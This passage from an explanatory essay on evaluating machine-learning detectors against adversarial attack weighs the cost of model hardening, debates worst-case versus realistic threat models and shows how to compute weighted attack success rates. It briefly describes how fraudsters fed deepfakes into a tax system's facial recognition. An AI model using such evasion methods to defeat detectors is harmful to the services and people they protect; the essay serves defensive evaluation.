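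Neither case needed a surrogate or a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that very few real attackers are known to have used gradients to harm a production system. But its researchers used them to attack Magika, a neural network that Google uses in production, and worked with Gmail researchers to build malware samples that evaded Gmail's whole detection pipeline. Methods from the research literature can therefore work on a large, well-defended service, even if criminals rarely use them.

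Operators learn mostly about attempts that failed or caused visible losses, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

The most relevant incident for the identity check happened in 2018, when two fraudsters in China used photographs of other people and a deepfake app to fool the facial recognition in a government tax system. They used a modified phone to feed the fakes directly into the system, which let them try as often as they liked. They then issued fake invoices through a shell company and obtained $77 million. An evaluation of that system should have included injected video and unlimited attempts, but the attackers apparently did not need an optimised perturbation.

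### Is worst-case testing worth the cost?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most businesses have no immediate need for hardened models. An attacker with white-box access usually has easier options. Someone who can alter a hospital's scans unnoticed could alter the patient's record instead, and malware authors can buy tools that disguise their code. Raff and colleagues also say hardening can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, although Dyrmishi and colleagues put the figure at only eight to ten times.

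Their main argument concerns ordinary errors. Let A be the normal model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost through hardening. Assume that every attack beats the normal model, that the hardened model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as ordinary ones, and that all errors cost the same. Ignoring the cost of training, hardening breaks even when

z = p · A

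If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. At the identity-check service, where one session in 1,000 is a fake, the limit would be 0.095 points.

The equal costs matter a great deal here, as Raff and colleagues recognise. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the limit becomes

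z = k · p · A / (1 − p + k · p)

With k = 100, the identity-check service could accept a loss of 8.6 points.

An evaluator can replace the assumption about how well hardening works with measured rates. If u₀ and u₁ are the shares of attacked fakes that get through before and after hardening, the largest acceptable rise in the error on ordinary inputs is

z = k · p · (u₀ − u₁) / (1 − p)

Whether to adopt the defence depends on how likely each case is, as the invented figures in the earlier minimum report illustrate. In C1 with an adaptive attacker, hardening lowered the share of fakes that got through, counting ordinary misses, from 62.4% to 49.4%. With k = 100 and one attacked fake per 1,000 sessions, that would justify a rise of up to 1.3 points in false alarms, and the actual rise was 0.5. In C8, the share that got through rose from 15.4% to 19.0%, so hardening had no benefit to offset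 the extra false alarms. If all attackers were in one of these two cases, hardening would be worthwhile only if slightly more than half of them were in C1.

Raff and colleagues prefer cheaper safeguards, such as requiring a payment card to register, adding hand-written rules, and retraining every quarter so that old attacks stop working. They also recommend thoroughly checking a random sample of inputs to put an upper bound on p, the fraction of inputs that are attacks. If reviewers check 3,000 random sessions and find no attacks, p is probably below 0.1%, provided the reviewers can recognise an attack.

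Eykholt and colleagues add that worst-case assumptions have held back useful defences. Reviewers expect a defence to survive an attacker who knows everything and can query without limit, so researchers neglect measures that only slow attackers down. They cite an implausible attacker from one study, a hospital employee who evades a system that looks for improper access to patient records. The study assumes the employee has the detection model, which normally only the hospital's IT staff could obtain.

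Supporters of worst-case testing reply that the details of a detector don't stay secret. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) assumes that attackers know the detector, because the code or design is often public and attackers can infer or steal the rest. Theft doesn't always take much skill. For example, the facial recognition company Clearview AI exposed its source code and credentials through a misconfigured server.

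The principle behind this view comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century writer on military codes, who held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) grants that secrecy makes an attacker's work harder, but argues that relying on it is risky and can create a false sense of security.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) assumes a powerful attacker so that the result reflects the strength of the defence rather than the limits of whoever attacked it. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) makes a similar case for adaptive tests.

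The two sides are partly answering different questions. Raff and colleagues ask whether a company should pay for a hardened model, while the others mostly ask how to find out whether a defence works. A company could get a bad result from a white-box test and still reasonably spend its money on account checks instead of a hardened model. Raff and colleagues also rate evasion by attackers with partial or little knowledge as realistic. They list governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models as exceptions to their advice, so a bank's identity check falls under the exceptions.

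How fast attackers will improve is still disputed. Raff and colleagues expect that if companies strengthen everything else, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest route. Once the grid exists, a white-box test takes little extra work, so there is good reason to run one even where there is little reason to harden the model. A detector that does well on this test can also be trusted more against weaker attackers, whereas good results against a weak attacker are little evidence of how it would perform against stronger ones.

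### A weighted estimate

If several cases are plausible, the evaluator can combine their results by giving each case c a weight w, the expected share of attack attempts that fall into it:

weighted ASR = Σ w_c · ASR_c

The number of surrogate-target pairs in the grid is no guide to these weights.

The table illustrates the method with results from Serrano and colleagues. It compares two of their training strategies under two invented sets of weights, listed in the order C1, C3, C5, C7. Their surrogates all had the defender's training data, so C5 and C7 here stand for attacks on unfamiliar inputs. The figures include ordinary errors.

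| Attacks used in training | C1 | C3 | C5 | C7 | Weights 10, 40, 10, 40% | Weights 0, 10, 10, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% | 63.7% | 56.8% |
| All three, several surrogates | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% | 31.5% | 52.0% |
| FPBA, several surrogates | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% | 38.1% | 46.7% |

For the second row and the first set of weights, the calculation is 0.1 × 5.2 + 0.4 × 6.2 + 0.1 × 57.3 + 0.4 × 57.0 = 31.5. Training on all three attacks is better if half of the attacks use familiar inputs, but training on FPBA alone is better if 90% use unfamiliar ones.

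Training on the mixture of attacks gives an ASR 20 to 27 points lower than FPBA training on familiar inputs, but about 8 points higher on unfamiliar ones. FPBA training therefore becomes the better choice once unfamiliar inputs make up 71% to 78% of attacks, depending on how often the architectures match. Since the architecture matters little to this choice, the company should focus on finding out how closely its traffic resembles the training data.

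### Reporting ranges and revising them

Few operators could defend a weight of exactly 40%, so it is more honest to give each weight a range and report the lowest and highest weighted ASR that the ranges allow. Suppose the company puts C1 at 0 to 10%, C3 at 10 to 40%, C5 at 10% and C7 at 40 to 80%, with a total of 100%. The weighted ASR is linear in the weights, so its lowest and highest values lie at corners of the allowed region, and the evaluator needs to check only those. For these strategies, the two sets of weights above are the corners that give those values.

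| Attacks used in training | Range of weighted ASR | Worst single case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 to 63.7% | 85.7% (C1) |
| All three, several surrogates | 31.5 to 52.0% | 57.3% (C5) |
| FPBA, several surrogates | 38.1 to 46.7% | 49.5% (C5) |

Evaluators should report the worst case alongside the range because attackers choose their methods. If one method works better than the rest, attackers will use it more often, and the weighted average will move towards the worst case. Even the worst case here is probably too low, since the benchmark has no adaptive attacks on the hardened detectors. A real report would need a column for those attacks.

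Within these ranges, the mixture gives an ASR at most 5.3 points higher than FPBA training does, and at most 6.6 points lower. Differences of that size could be due to chance in a study with five detectors and no repeated training runs. The data show that both strategies beat no hardening across the range, but don't settle which of the two is better.

Confirmed frauds can narrow the ranges, but slowly. If 30 of 40 confirmed fakes came from phones or tools absent from the training data, the estimated share of unfamiliar inputs is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 62 to 88%. That interval covers the whole region where the preferred strategy changes. The sample also omits every fake that nobody noticed. Confirmed frauds provide even less information about what the attacker knew, as Choi and colleagues' experiments suggest.

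The company should revise the weights when the answer to any of the four questions changes, for example because the supplier publishes its architecture or starts selling to anyone, session recordings leak, or the app launches in another country. It should also revise them after a jump in confirmed fraud or the launch of a new defence, since fraudsters will respond to the defence. A review every few months would catch changes that nobody announced.

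If only the weights change, the evaluator can recalculate the result without running any cases again, because the ASR for each case stays the same. If the detector has been retrained or a stronger attack has appeared, the evaluator has to run the affected cases again because their ASRs are out of date.
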